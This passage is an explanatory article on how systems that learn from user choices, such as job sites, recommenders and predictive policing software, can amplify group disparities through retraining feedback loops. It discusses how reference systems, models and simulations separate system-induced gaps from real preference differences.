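# Detecting compounding bias in systems that learn from preferences, and telling it apart from real differences in preference

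## How a system that learns from choices can produce the differences it measures

A preference system is a computer system that learns from people's choices or ratings and uses what it has learned to decide what to show, offer or produce next. Recommender systems pick videos, posts and products. Ad delivery systems decide which people in an advertiser's target audience see an advert. Dating apps use past likes and refusals to choose whose profile comes up next. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes hiring tools that scan résumés and predict job performance, so that human recruiters review only a shortlist. Chatbots are also preference systems, because they are partly trained on people's ratings or comparisons of answers and then produce more of what the raters liked.

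All systems that learn from choices help produce the data they learn from. When two groups differ in that data, some of the difference may come from what people want and some from what the system showed them earlier, and the two look alike in the data. An operator who confuses them can leave a gap that the system is creating or override what users actually want.

### Once round the loop

A hypothetical job site has equal numbers of women and men. In the first month it has no record of their choices, so it shows each person 100 adverts, 50 of them for engineering jobs. Men apply to 10 percent of the engineering adverts they see and women to 8 percent. The average man therefore sends five engineering applications and the average woman four.

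The site records these applications and retrains its model on them. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes the usual design, in which the model uses logs of past behaviour to estimate how likely each person is to respond to each item, sorts the items by that score and shows the top of the list. Women's scores for engineering come out slightly lower, so in the second month the site shows the average man 60 engineering adverts and the average woman 40. Their interest in engineering hasn't changed, and each still applies at the same rate as before, which now gives 6 applications from the man and 3.2 from the woman. The gap has grown from 1 application to 2.8.

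Then the site retrains on the second month's records. This cycle of showing, choosing, recording and retraining is a feedback loop, and each pass through it is a retraining round. The loop gain is the factor by which one round multiplies the gap. The gap keeps growing if the loop gain is above 1, and shrinks or settles if it is below 1.

Ranking can turn two percentage points of difference in interest into 20 adverts because people mostly look at the top of a list. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that small differences in score can therefore produce large differences in visibility, even when every score is perfectly accurate. Better prediction alone would not fix this. The site's estimate of interest also depends on what it counts. If it counts raw applications, the fall from 4 to 3.2 looks like women losing interest. If it divides applications by the number of adverts each person saw,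 it correctly gets 8 percent again, but it can do that only if it kept a record of exposure, meaning what each person was shown.

Feedback loops do not always amplify bias. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) simulated a recommender that initially underestimated one group's interest in an item. As the system gathered accurate new observations of what users liked, the error shrank to nearly zero.

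Zhang and Kuhn (2025), in *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, studied real sites similar to the invented one. They put 2,240 fictitious job seekers on China's four largest job boards in 2020 and 2021, in pairs that were identical except for declared gender and a matching name. They logged in to each profile at two-week intervals and, on three of those occasions, applied to the top ten jobs on its list. The share of adverts on a pair's lists that were unique to one gender rose from 9.74 percent before any applications to 17.60 percent in the last set of recommendations. The gap in stereotypically female wording, such as requests for patience or a pleasant appearance, grew from just over 0.04 standard deviations to more than 0.10.

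Every profile followed the same rule, so a difference in what men and women want cannot explain the widening. But the effects were small. Jobs recommended to women paid 0.2 percent less, and none of the other five job characteristics that Zhang and Kuhn tracked showed a significant trend. They attribute most of the gap to the boards matching adverts to declared gender, which they were already doing before any feedback loop started. Real applicants also don't automatically apply to the top listings, and those who ignore stereotyped suggestions might counteract the widening. Still, the study shows how algorithms can, as Zhang and Kuhn warn, "create the appearance" of men and women choosing different jobs when they have only seen different ones.

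### What leaves no record

If a woman never sees a job advert, she doesn't apply, and the log looks the same as if she had seen the advert and disliked it. De Pasquale and colleagues call this by its standard name, exposure bias. It is close to unavoidable in recommenders because only recommended items receive feedback (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, 2025, *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*). The problem is more severe for hiring tools. Pagan and colleagues observe that such a tool learns about the skills of only the candidates the employer hired. If it was wrong about the rejected candidates, nothing in its data will ever correct the error.

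Users, like items, can drop out of the record. In another simulation by Pagan and colleagues, users who got no recommendation left the platform, and newcomers tended to resemble the users who remained. A group with less initial interest in the content fell from 504 of 1,000 users to 89. The remaining users were mostly people who liked what the system offered, so a survey of them would have shown high satisfaction.

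The same process produces popularity bias among items. *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems* (Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues, 2023) found no agreed definition of the term. Some researchers use it for any emphasis on popular items, others only for recommending them more often than their popularity warrants. The narrower meaning is more useful here because some differences in popularity exist without any algorithm. Some films appeal to more people, and some jobs pay better. The problem arises when a popular item is ranked high, more people see it and choose it, and the next round of training treats the extra choices as further evidence of appeal. This finding was already familiar by 2020, when *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* collected simulations in which popular items became more popular and obscure ones more obscure. The 2023 survey also cites a field test at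 a North American retailer where recommendations raised sales of niche products but raised sales of popular products more, so overall sales became less diverse.

Popularity bias does not always widen a gap between groups of users. On a job site where men heavily outnumbered women, the popular adverts would largely be the men's favourites, and the site would show them to women too. The two groups' lists could then look alike while serving women badly.

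### When is a gap the system's doing?

A disparity is a measured difference between groups in what they see, choose or receive, whether or not the difference is unfair. If women on the job site really are a little less interested in engineering, then showing the average woman somewhat fewer engineering adverts may be good service. Klimashevskaia and colleagues similarly argue that recommending bestsellers is not unfair in itself, and that anyone who objects has to say which principle of fairness it violates.

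*Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (Yu and Saint-Jacques, 2022), based on work at LinkedIn, sets two conditions for a measure of algorithmic bias. The measure should capture only what the algorithm adds, and it should not change with differences between groups in preferences or qualifications. The paper also distinguishes opportunities, which the platform controls, such as a notification about a new job, from outcomes, which need somebody's cooperation, such as an application. These conditions are rather convenient for a platform, since the measure leaves out whatever users bring with them, but they still seem right for deciding what to fix in the algorithm.

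Meeting them takes a comparison. Suppose the same people had used some other system, with a stated rule for what to show. Call that the reference system. Then:

observed gap = gap under the reference system + change that the deployed system makes

The gap under the reference system is the preference-driven disparity, and the change in that gap under the system being studied is the system-induced disparity. *Making Amplification Measurable* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) defines amplification on social media in much the same way, as the change in distribution under one algorithm compared with another, "holding user behavior constant". No one uses both systems at the same moment, so separating the two disparities always requires an experiment or an estimate.

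The change can be negative. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), a study of the social network X, a value of zero means that a type of post is equally common in the ranked feed and the newest-first feed, and a value below zero means that ranking makes it rarer. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), an earlier audit of the same network, found that people on the ranked timeline saw news from less extreme sources than people on the newest-first timeline, and saw news from sources close to their own politics less often. The researchers had predicted the opposite of both results.

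A skew in delivery does not by itself show that men and women have different preferences. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) placed adverts for delivery drivers at Domino's and Instacart, which have similar requirements but different proportions of men among their drivers. On Facebook, the audience for the Domino's advert included a higher proportion of men than the audience for the Instacart advert, while LinkedIn showed no gender skew. Because the requirements are similar, qualifications are an unlikely explanation for Facebook's result, but the test does not show whether men and women on Facebook respond differently to the two companies, or whether they would if both groups saw the adverts equally often.

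### The choice of reference can change the verdict

We can compare the job site's second month, when the gap was 2.8 applications, with three alternatives. Under random order, everyone sees 50 engineering adverts, as in the first month. Under newest first, each person sees the latest adverts from the employers they follow. We assume that the sign-up page suggests engineering firms mostly to men, so men see 60 engineering adverts and women see 40. Under delivery by eligible audience, the site divides the engineering adverts between men and women according to who holds an engineering degree, and we assume that 70 percent of the degree holders are men. For simplicity, the application rates stay at 10 and 8 percent in every case.

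| Reference system | Engineering adverts seen (man / woman) | Applications (man / woman) | Gap under the reference | Change that the deployed system makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 50 / 50 | 5.0 / 4.0 | 1.0 | +1.8 |
| Newest first | 60 / 40 | 6.0 / 3.2 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Eligible audience | 70 / 30 | 7.0 / 2.4 | 4.6 | −1.8 |

So correct calculations for the same site in the same month can show that it produces most of the gap, none of it, or a negative share of it.

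The baseline deserves the most suspicion, because newest first is the usual choice and sounds neutral. Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich explain the problem in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* (2023). A newest-first feed draws on the accounts a person follows, and people follow accounts partly because the platform once showed or suggested them. Any past favouritism is therefore already in the baseline, and the comparison subtracts it. Lum and Lazovich simulated 100 accounts with identical interests and had the ranking algorithm boost some of them for no reason. In each round, users had a 5 percent chance of following each account they saw. After 50 rounds, they compared the boosted accounts' exposure with what newest first would have given them, and found no amplification at any strength of boost. When they repeated the calculation with a follow network that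 had grown without favouritism, strongly boosted accounts got about four times the exposure. They acknowledge that real users don't follow accounts at random, but the mechanism hardly depends on that.

Showing the newest posts first also favours whoever posts most. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models such a feed by making each followed account's visibility proportional to how much it posts. On a job site, this order would favour an employer who uploads 50 adverts a day.

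The eligible-audience reference has a different weakness. It counts the shortage of women with engineering degrees as "preference-driven", though a degree is not a preference and some people without one might do the job well. In practice, the label covers everything people bring to the system.

Stray and colleagues conclude that no baseline is universally correct and that comparing several is more useful. That is sensible, as long as nobody uses it to justify picking the most flattering baseline after seeing the results. Different baselines suit different questions. Random order comes closest to showing what people would choose if they all saw the same things, although it would work badly on a real job site. Newest first is the right comparison for someone deciding whether to switch the ranking off. Delivery by eligible audience suits a regulator who wants to know whether an advert reached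 the people who could take the job.

### Preferences with a history

Every row of the table takes the 10 and 8 percent as given. But a woman who has used the site for five years may apply less often because she has seldom seen an engineering advert. She would then have an induced preference, meaning one she holds partly because of what the system showed her earlier. In a theoretical model from researchers at Facebook, even a slight drift of this kind leads to more and more recommendations from one category. Moving her to random order today would not undo the effect, so the comparison would count it as part of what she wants.

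Whether it belongs there depends on when the reference system is supposed to have started. Her present tastes count as her own if the reference starts today, but not if it had been running since her first visit. Nobody can go back and run that earlier reference for existing users. The closest substitute is a group kept apart from the beginning, like the 1 percent of Twitter users who, according to Stray and colleagues, had only ever had a chronological feed, though even those users still interacted with everyone else.

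The people who run such a system can find out whether the gap is growing by measuring it the same way after every retraining round, without a reference system. But they can't tell from the trend what is causing the gap. The gap on the job site could widen because a hospital chain has started hiring and many women prefer its jobs, and it could stay at 2.8 applications for years while the site produces most of it.

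## Mathematical models of when a small gap grows

The shortest model of a feedback loop is one line of algebra:

next gap = k × gap + c

Each round multiplies the gap by k, the loop gain, and then adds c, the new contribution from sources such as a lasting difference in what people want. With k = 1.1 and c = 0, a gap of 2 percentage points grows to more than 5 points after ten rounds. With k = 0.9 and c = 0.2, the gap settles at 2 points whatever its starting size, because a 2-point gap shrinks by a tenth each round, or 0.2 points, and c adds the same amount back. In general, when k is between 0 and 1, the gap settles at c ÷ (1 − k).

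A growing gap doesn't prove that the loop gain, k, is above 1. With k = 0.9 and c = 0.2, a gap that starts at 0.5 points rises to 0.65, then to 0.785, and is close to 1.5 after ten rounds. A settled gap isn't harmless either. The loop eventually holds this one at 2 points, ten times the 0.2 points it would be if k were zero and c stayed the same.

The loop gain k can also be negative. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) contrasts recommendations, which tend to be self-fulfilling because people click on whatever ranks high, with traffic forecasts, which can be self-defeating because drivers jam the recommended road. When k is negative and c is zero, the gap changes sign each round, and it shrinks toward zero if k is above −1.

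If the gap has an upper limit, the loop gain can't stay above 1 forever. On the invented job site, each person sees 100 adverts and men apply to 10 percent of the engineering adverts they see, so the gap in applications can't exceed 10.

### Patrols and the urn

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen so that police can patrol there. It has the same weakness as the job site, because patrols discover crimes only where they go. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces the problem to one officer, two areas and an urn. Red balls stand for recorded crimes in area A and black balls for recorded crimes in area B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area, so on average patrols are proportional to recorded crimes. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into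 the urn. The officer is assumed to find crimes at each area's true crime rate, which is a generous assumption about the police.

Suppose that the true rates are equal. The chance that the next new ball is red is then the share of red balls already in the urn, so the expected share never changes and the loop gain is 1 on average. But the share in a single urn drifts early on and then settles at a level set by chance in the early draws. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely, and there is a one in five chance that one area ends up with more than 90 percent of the patrols. If it starts with 100 of each, about 19 urns in 20 settle between 43 and 57 percent. An officer who follows the urn never learns that the areas are the same, although one who chose between them by tossing a coin each morning eventually would.

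Ensign and colleagues prove that if the rates are 10 percent in A and 11 percent in B, B ends up with all the patrols. This happens because new entries always favour B more than the record that produced them. An even record produces new entries that favour B by 1.1 to 1, and a record that favours B by 2 to 1 produces entries that favour it by 2.2 to 1.

The proof shows where the shares end up, but not how long they take to get there. Old entries stay in the urn, which slows the drift enormously. From an even start, area A's record has to grow about 58-fold before B's share passes 60 percent, and about 3.5 billion-fold before it passes 90 percent. A system that retrained only on the latest round would multiply B's odds by 1.1 each time and pass 90 percent in 24 rounds. How fast a system discards old data can therefore matter more than how different the groups are. In their simulations, Ensign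 and colleagues gave each ball a 1 percent chance of disappearing each round. Using estimates of drug use in Oakland, they found that an area that merited 56.7 percent of the patrols drifted towards getting all of them over 1,000 simulated days. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) reports that patrols also became less even over about a year in a simulation of Baltimore.

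Real software can concentrate visits more than the urn model does. According to Ensign and colleagues, the commercial program PredPol sends officers each day to the areas with the highest predictions. If the officer in the model followed a greedy rule, always going to the area with the longer record, the first area to get ahead would receive every later visit, even if it had the same crime rate as the other area or a lower one. Proportional allocation, by contrast, eventually favours the area with more crime. A ranked list that shows people only its top entries is closer to the greedy rule.

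Ensign and colleagues propose filtering the software's data without changing the software itself. If the officer spends 90 percent of days in A, discoveries there will outnumber those in B by nine to one even when the crime rates are equal. So the department discards 90 percent of the crimes discovered in A and 10 percent of those discovered in B. This leaves 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 of the true rate in A and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 of the true rate in B, so the new entries reflect the true rates whatever the record said before. Weighting each discovery by the inverse of the chance of a visit also corrects the bias, without discarding any data. The job site makes a similar correction when it divides applications by adverts seen. Neither version works under the greedy rule, because an area that is never visited has no discoveries to filter or weight.

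Unlike crimes that patrols discover, crimes that residents report enter the record regardless of where the patrols are. Ensign and colleagues stress that such reports can't remove the distortion entirely, but their formula suggests that reports can remove most of it. If reports count as much as discoveries and both follow the true rates of 10 and 11 percent, B settles at 53.6 percent of the patrols, compared with its correct share of 52.4 percent. But reports don't always follow the true rates, because residents of some areas report more than others. Ensign and colleagues concede that their correction might fail in that case.

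### Which part of the system the loop alters

Filtering repairs a feedback loop that runs through the data, but loops can also run through other parts of the pipeline. Pagan and colleagues, whose simulations appeared earlier, classify loops by the part of the pipeline that a decision changes.

| Loop | What the decision alters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the system | Non-native speakers give up on a speech recogniser that misunderstands them |
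| Individual | What people are like or want | News recommendations shift a reader's opinions |
| Feature | What the system measures about people | Time spent on a type of video depends on how often it was on offer |
| Model | Which cases enter the training data | A lender learns about repayment only from people who got loans |
| Outcome | The result that the system predicts | A high interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default |

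The urn is a model loop, and its correction would not help when dissatisfied users have already left a speech recogniser or when a reader's opinions have already changed. Pagan and colleagues also point out that one system can contain several of these loops, so removing one may leave the gap growing through another.

### Users who leave

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) models a sampling loop. In each round, the operator trains a single model to minimise the average error over its current users. Some users then leave, more of them from groups with larger errors, and a fixed number of new users joins from each group. A larger group counts for more in the average, so the model fits that group better and more of its members stay.

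In their smallest example, half the users want the answer −1 and half want +1, but the system gives everybody the same number. Each user's loss is the squared distance between that number and the one they want. With equal groups, the best number is 0, everyone's loss is 1, and the assumed retention rule, e^(−loss), keeps 37 percent of each group.

Suppose one group now has 10 users more than its balanced size and the other has 10 fewer. At the ordinary rate, 3.7 of the 10 extra users stay. The system's number has also moved slightly towards the larger group, and the better fit keeps about 7.4 more of its members than before, so the surplus is now about 11. The loop gain is 3/e, or about 1.10, so any disturbance to the balance will grow. Hashimoto and colleagues show that the system then moves towards the answer that one group wants.

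Faster departures can reduce the loop gain. If users were twice as sensitive to loss, so that only 14 percent stayed, the gain would fall to 0.68, because newcomers arrive in equal numbers and would outweigh the surplus.

The instability arises only when serving one group better means serving the other worse. A system that could tell the two groups apart and give each its own answer would avoid it. When there is such a conflict, the instability can arise even if the groups start out equal in size and treatment. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups that began with 1,000 users each and similar, high accuracy. Random fluctuations led to a gap, and after 500 rounds almost none of the data came from one of the groups.

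### Employers who judge some groups better

*The Feedback Loop of Statistical Discrimination*, by Baek and Makhdoumi, models how an employer can stop hiring from a group even though its members keep applying. Skill has the same distribution in every group, but the employer sees only a noisy score for each applicant. The noisier a group's scores, the closer the employer's estimates of skill stay to the average, and it hires everyone whose estimate clears a fixed bar. The key assumption is that hiring more people from a group in one round makes that group's scores less noisy in the next. When a group's scores are very noisy, hardly anyone clears the bar, so the employer hires few people from that group and learns even less about it.

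The result is a threshold, which lies where the noise has about twice the variance of skill in the settings that Baek and Makhdoumi plot, with a bar one standard deviation above average skill. If a group starts just below the threshold, at 1.9 times, the employer hires 4.4 percent of its applicants at first, and the rate rises to 6.7 percent. For an otherwise identical group that starts at 2.1 times, the rate falls from 3.9 percent to zero. The loop gain is about 1.2 near the threshold and about 0.8 near the steady hiring rate, so the same employer magnifies a small disturbance near the threshold and damps it near the steady rate.

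Smaller groups do worse, because the same hiring rate yields fewer hires to learn from. If the hiring bar stays the same, shrinking the group by a twelfth leaves no steady hiring rate above zero, so the group ends with no hires whatever its starting rate.

Because of this threshold, Baek and Makhdoumi also favour short, drastic interventions over long, mild ones. One round of hiring from the disadvantaged group at an established group's steady rate is enough, provided the disadvantaged group has a steady rate of its own. The effects of milder interventions that never cross the threshold fade once the interventions stop, even if they lasted years. This advice depends on their assumption that only recent hires are informative. They note that in models where old data keep their full value, an employer learns as much from 100 hires in one round as from one hire in each of 100 rounds.

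### Taste that drifts towards what is shown

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, model the feedback loop between a recommender and a single user. The recommender gives each item a score, which is positive if the predicted chance that the user will like the item is above one half. They assume that the user's real chance of liking an item is slightly higher than predicted when the score is positive, and slightly lower when it is negative. Correcting this error makes the recommender's scores more extreme, and the user's preferences then become slightly more extreme than the new predictions.

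Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, if the items are varied enough, the user's estimated preferences become stronger overall in every round. The only equilibrium is a user with no preferences, and even the slightest preference moves the system away from it. The loop gain is above 1 for any amount of drift, so no amount is small enough to be safe.

That conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. The equations define the user's true taste relative to the system's current estimate, so nothing pulls the user back towards an earlier taste. A strong enough pull towards old habits would bring the loop gain below 1. The equations also apply the drift to every item, including items the user has never seen. The proof does not establish a speed, which Kalimeris and colleagues leave as an open question.

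A three-week experiment on Facebook, with 37,000 users in each group, cut the scores of borderline videos to a tenth for users who had been seeing many of them. Those users saw fewer such videos and interacted with content up to 2 percent more. The result supports limiting exposure, but the experiment didn't test whether exposure had changed anyone's taste.

In a simpler drift model from De Pasquale and colleagues, a gap grows towards its maximum even though the loop gain is below 1. Each user has an interest in political news between 0 and 1. The system shows content at 1 to everybody above 0.5 and content at 0 to everybody else, and each round moves a user's interest part of the way towards what they saw. If two groups average 0.6 and 0.4 and each move is a tenth of the distance, then next gap = 0.9 × gap + 0.1. The gap rises from 0.2 to 0.72 in ten rounds and approaches 1. It grows because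 of the constant term c, here 0.1, which comes from an all-or-nothing rule that treats users at 0.51 and 0.49 as opposites. Mixing in random content lowers c and so lowers the level at which the gap settles.

### When retraining settles

Performative prediction is the general theory of predictions that change what they predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, ask when repeated retraining stops changing the model. Their answer is a condition on three quantities:

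ε < γ/β

The sensitivity, ε, is how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit. The curvature, γ, measures how sharply the training error rises as the model moves away from its best fit. The smoothness constant, β, limits how quickly the slope of that error can change when the model or the data change. The condition can be rearranged as εβ/γ < 1, and this ratio is an upper bound on the loop gain. If two copies of a system start from different models, one retraining leaves them at most εβ/γ times as far apart as they were. When the ratio is below 1, repeated retraining therefore leads to the same final model from any starting point.

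A model can stop changing under retraining and still enlarge the gap between two groups. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a biased coin, which can represent two groups whose chances of success would be 60 and 40 percent without predictions. Suppose each prediction moves a group's actual chance further from 50 percent, by 30 percent of the distance between the prediction and 50 percent. Retraining then settles at about 64 and 36 percent, and the gap grows from 20 points to nearly 29. The predictions are now correct because they match the outcomes they help to cause, so checking the model's accuracy would not reveal a problem.

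If any of the assumptions fails, retraining may never converge. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' counterexamples, the outcome is always 0 when the model predicts at least one half and always 1 when it predicts less, so with each retraining the prediction switches between 0 and 1 forever. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise says that convergence is not guaranteed once an assumption fails, which is a weaker claim than saying that the gap will grow.

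Hardt shows how predictions can settle even when a system strongly influences outcomes. In his model, each outcome is a stable part, such as the quality of a video, plus the current prediction multiplied by a feedback strength. Regularisation, a penalty on large predictions, divides the loop gain by 1 plus the size of the penalty. A feedback strength of 1.1 with a penalty of 0.3 gives a loop gain of 0.85, so the predictions settle. They end up at five times the stable part, which keeps the videos in the right order but exaggerates the differences between them. Even the order can be wrong if the system influences some people or items more than others.

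This result is more hopeful than the urn model's because Hardt's proof assumes ample data on every kind of case, however rarely the system shows it. The urn model counts crimes without dividing by visits, and the employer in Baek and Makhdoumi's model eventually has no recent hires from a group to learn from. An operator who wants Hardt's result needs to record how often the system shows each kind of case and keep showing every kind at least occasionally.

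De Pasquale and colleagues extend the analysis to creators, who supply the content. They treat users, creators and the recommender as three linked systems, as control engineers treat the parts of a machine. In one example there are two groups of 100 users and one group of 10. The site shows each group its favourite creator, and each group gets a satisfaction of 0.9. Creators need 10 percent of the views to stay, but the small group's favourite receives only 10 of the 210, so that creator probably leaves. The small group's best remaining creator would give it a satisfaction of only 0.2. The gap in satisfaction between the groups is zero until the creator leaves, so measuring its growth from round to round would give no warning. Guaranteeing each creator exposure in proportion to how much users value them prevents the loss without promoting a creator whom hardly anyone wants.

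### From the model to a real system

Every proof here assumes a rule for how people respond, and an operator rarely knows that rule, as Perdomo and colleagues acknowledge of their own framework. They also require the rule to stay fixed, so that deploying the same model at two times produces the same data. People with induced preferences violate this requirement because their responses change as they use the system. Kalimeris and colleagues add that many real recommenders don't meet the framework's conditions. De Pasquale and colleagues call their simulations "intentionally simple" and list the scarcity of validated models among the field's main obstacles.

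Hardt proves that three successive rounds of data are enough to calculate the loop gain if the environment doesn't change. For example, gaps of 0.5, 0.65 and 0.785 points rise by 0.15 and then by 0.135, and the ratio of the second rise to the first is the loop gain, 0.9. But if c had risen from 0.2 to 0.25 before the last round, perhaps because a new employer had joined the site, the last gap would have been 0.835. The same calculation would then give 1.23, and a gap that was going to level off would appear to be growing without limit. Sampling error makes the ratio even less reliable, which is one reason why detection takes time.

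Knowing k and c exactly is not enough to determine how much of the gap comes from people's own preferences. For example, with k = 0.9 and c = 0.2, the gap settles at 2 points, which has two possible explanations. In the first, men and women really differ by 2 points, and each round's choices reflect nine tenths of what the site showed and one tenth of what people want, so the site ends up at the true difference. In the second, they differ by only 0.2 points, and the site adds nine tenths of the previous gap in every round. Both explanations produce the same numbers in every round. Distinguishing them requires a reference system that removes the site's influence, where the gap would be 2 points in the first case and 0.2 in the second.

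## Simulations and trials of repeated retraining

A simulation can provide the reference system that a real site usually lacks. Its designers decide what the simulated people want, and they can run the same people through two versions of a system, one that retrains after every round and one that trains once and then stays fixed. A lasting difference between the versions must come from retraining. However, simulated people respond only in ways the designers thought of, and some results depend heavily on the designers' choices.

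### Training once and training every round

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) compared training a recommender once with retraining it every round, using 100 simulated users whose tastes never changed. In each round, every user chose one item based on taste and the item's place in the list, with tenth place given about a sixth of the weight of first. When the recommender trained once, similar users' choices became slightly more alike than ideal recommendations would have made them, and then the effect faded. When it retrained every round, their choices kept growing more alike, with no matching gain in how well the items suited them. Users whose choices had converged more tended to benefit less from the system.

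The comparison may exaggerate the effect of retraining. A recommender trained only once could suggest only items that existed at that time, and nobody chose the same item twice, so its influence would probably have faded anyway. Mansoury and colleagues later compared groups of users in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) and found stronger effects for the minority group.

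Recent work replaces the invented users with real schedules. *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (Weng, Mauro and colleagues, 2026) used GPS records from Boston, Chicago, Detroit and San Francisco to simulate 4,000 to 8,000 residents in each area, with equal numbers from neighbourhoods in each quarter of the income range. The residents kept their recorded timetables, and the simulation changed only where they ate. For each food trip, the recommender listed 20 venues within reach that had room, and the resident picked one. The recommender retrained at the end of each week on the last four months of visits, for about three simulated years. In a control condition, it trained only once.

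With weekly retraining, between 21 and 71 percent of venues got no visits from simulated residents, depending on the area and the algorithm. In the control condition, the figure was 5 to 30 percent. To find the share of the loss that retraining caused, Weng and colleagues subtract the control figure from the retraining figure and divide by the retraining figure. For example, if 60 percent of venues are unvisited with retraining and 20 percent without it, retraining accounts for 40 of the 60 points, or two thirds. In their results, this share ranges from 55 to 75 percent.

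Venues are lost because one that goes four months without a visit drops out of the training data, and the recommender stops listing it. In the main version of the simulation, residents always follow the recommendations, so nobody can rediscover the place, whereas real people might walk past it or hear about it from friends. When a simulated resident ignores the list, the program sends them to the venue they actually visited, which puts that venue back on record. The losses should therefore be smaller when residents follow the recommendations less often. Each area also had more venues than simulated residents, so an "empty" venue is one that a small sample stopped visiting, and it may have had plenty of other customers.

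The losses were concentrated in neighbourhoods that were already quiet. An increase of one standard deviation in a neighbourhood's activity was associated with 48 percent lower odds that a venue there would end up empty. Weng and colleagues also stress that lower-income neighbourhoods lost more, but that relationship is much weaker, with 8 percent lower odds for each standard deviation increase in income.

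### Retraining can narrow a gap as well as widen it

Weng and colleagues also measured whom the residents met. Their segregation score is 0 for a person who spends equal time around people from each of the four income groups and 1 for a person who meets only one group:

segregation = ⅔ × the sum, over the four groups, of the distance between the group's share of contact and one quarter

Someone whose contact splits 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent scores 0.27, slightly below the average of 0.291 for the real visits in Boston. The simulation of Boston gave these results after nearly three years of retraining:

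| What the algorithm learns from | Accuracy on past visits | Segregation | Venues without visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The resident's own visits | 0.322 | 0.353 | 46% |
| Similar venues | 0.308 | 0.283 | 21% |
| Similar people | 0.271 | 0.225 | 62% |
| Everybody's movements | 0.066 | 0.182 | 47% |

The most accurate algorithm segregated residents the most in all four areas, leaving them 15 to 21 percent more segregated than their real visits did. Retraining caused about three quarters of that excess. But retraining lowered segregation under the two algorithms that rely most on other people's visits. An algorithm that learns from a resident's own visits keeps sending that person back to familiar places. One that learns from similar people or from the whole population sends residents of every income group to the same popular venues, which mixes them but leaves other venues empty. Weekly retraining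 on the same residents can therefore widen or narrow a gap depending on the algorithm, and one disparity can shrink while another grows.

Operators commonly choose the algorithm that is most accurate on past visits, which here would be the most segregating one every time. Switching to the algorithm based on similar venues would reduce both problems and lose only 4 to 5 percent of the accuracy.

The size of the effect again depends on the reference system. The most accurate algorithm adds 0.062 to the segregation score in Boston compared with people's real visits. It adds 0.190, three times as much, compared with a random choice among the venues within reach, which gives a score of 0.163. Most of the difference between those references existed before the simulated recommender suggested anything. It comes from people's habits, tastes and budgets, and perhaps from the apps they were already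 using when Weng and colleagues' data provider recorded their trips in 2016 and 2017.

The direction of the change can also depend on the data. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* replays 300 days of Baltimore's crime records to compare PredPol with hot spots policing, the older practice of sending officers where crimes have clustered. One version of hot spots policing uses only the last month of records, and another uses all records since the start of 2018. The researchers ran each system in eight settings, which differed in the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents reported crimes.

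Patrols became less proportional to crime across neighbourhoods in all eight settings under PredPol. The same happened in six settings under the version with one month of records and in three under the version with the long memory. This fits the urn model, in which old entries slow the drift. Even so, PredPol was the fairest system on average in most settings, because it started from a smaller gap. A longer run might have reversed that ranking, so an operator needs to know both how large a gap is and how fast it is growing.

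When PredPol used records of all crimes, its patrols shifted towards mostly White neighbourhoods in most settings. When it used only aggravated assaults, they shifted towards mostly Black neighbourhoods. Some of the racial gaps shrank during the 300 days, but the researchers warn that these gaps may have gone on to reopen in the opposite direction. For example, if Black neighbourhoods start with 2 percentage points more of the patrols than White ones, and the balance shifts towards White neighbourhoods by 1 point every 100 days, the gap closes by day 200 and then White neighbourhoods get more. Researchers who stopped on day 200 would conclude that the bias had gone. The warning is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers point out that whenever a gap shrank, patrols had shifted towards the group that started with fewer, but this is true of any shrinking gap.

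A more serious problem is that the Baltimore study has no comparison run in which the system trains only once. The study uses real crimes, whose distribution changes with the weather and police policy, so a trend over 300 days mixes those changes with the effect of the feedback loop. The researchers limited the run to 300 days partly for this reason, but January to October still includes a change of seasons. They also treat the recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened, so their ground truth already includes any bias in Baltimore's past policing.

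### Do corrections last?

A correction that works at first may lose its effect as the system retrains, and few researchers have checked for this. Stoecker and colleagues screened 347 papers for corrections tested over several rounds of retraining or on live users, and found 24. Thirteen of these measured only performance, such as clicks, and only six or seven measured both performance and fairness. The live tests also mostly measured performance, although 17 of the 24 papers had an author in industry, where people have access to real users. Stoecker and colleagues also report that 115 of the 127 studies of popularity bias in an earlier survey relied on offline tests that never updated the model.

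Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026), in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, tested two widely used corrections over 50 rounds. In each round, every simulated user picked one item at random from a recommended list of 30, and then the algorithm retrained. Both corrections reorder the list. xQuAD moves less popular items up, and calibration matches the list's mix of popular and obscure items to the user's history.

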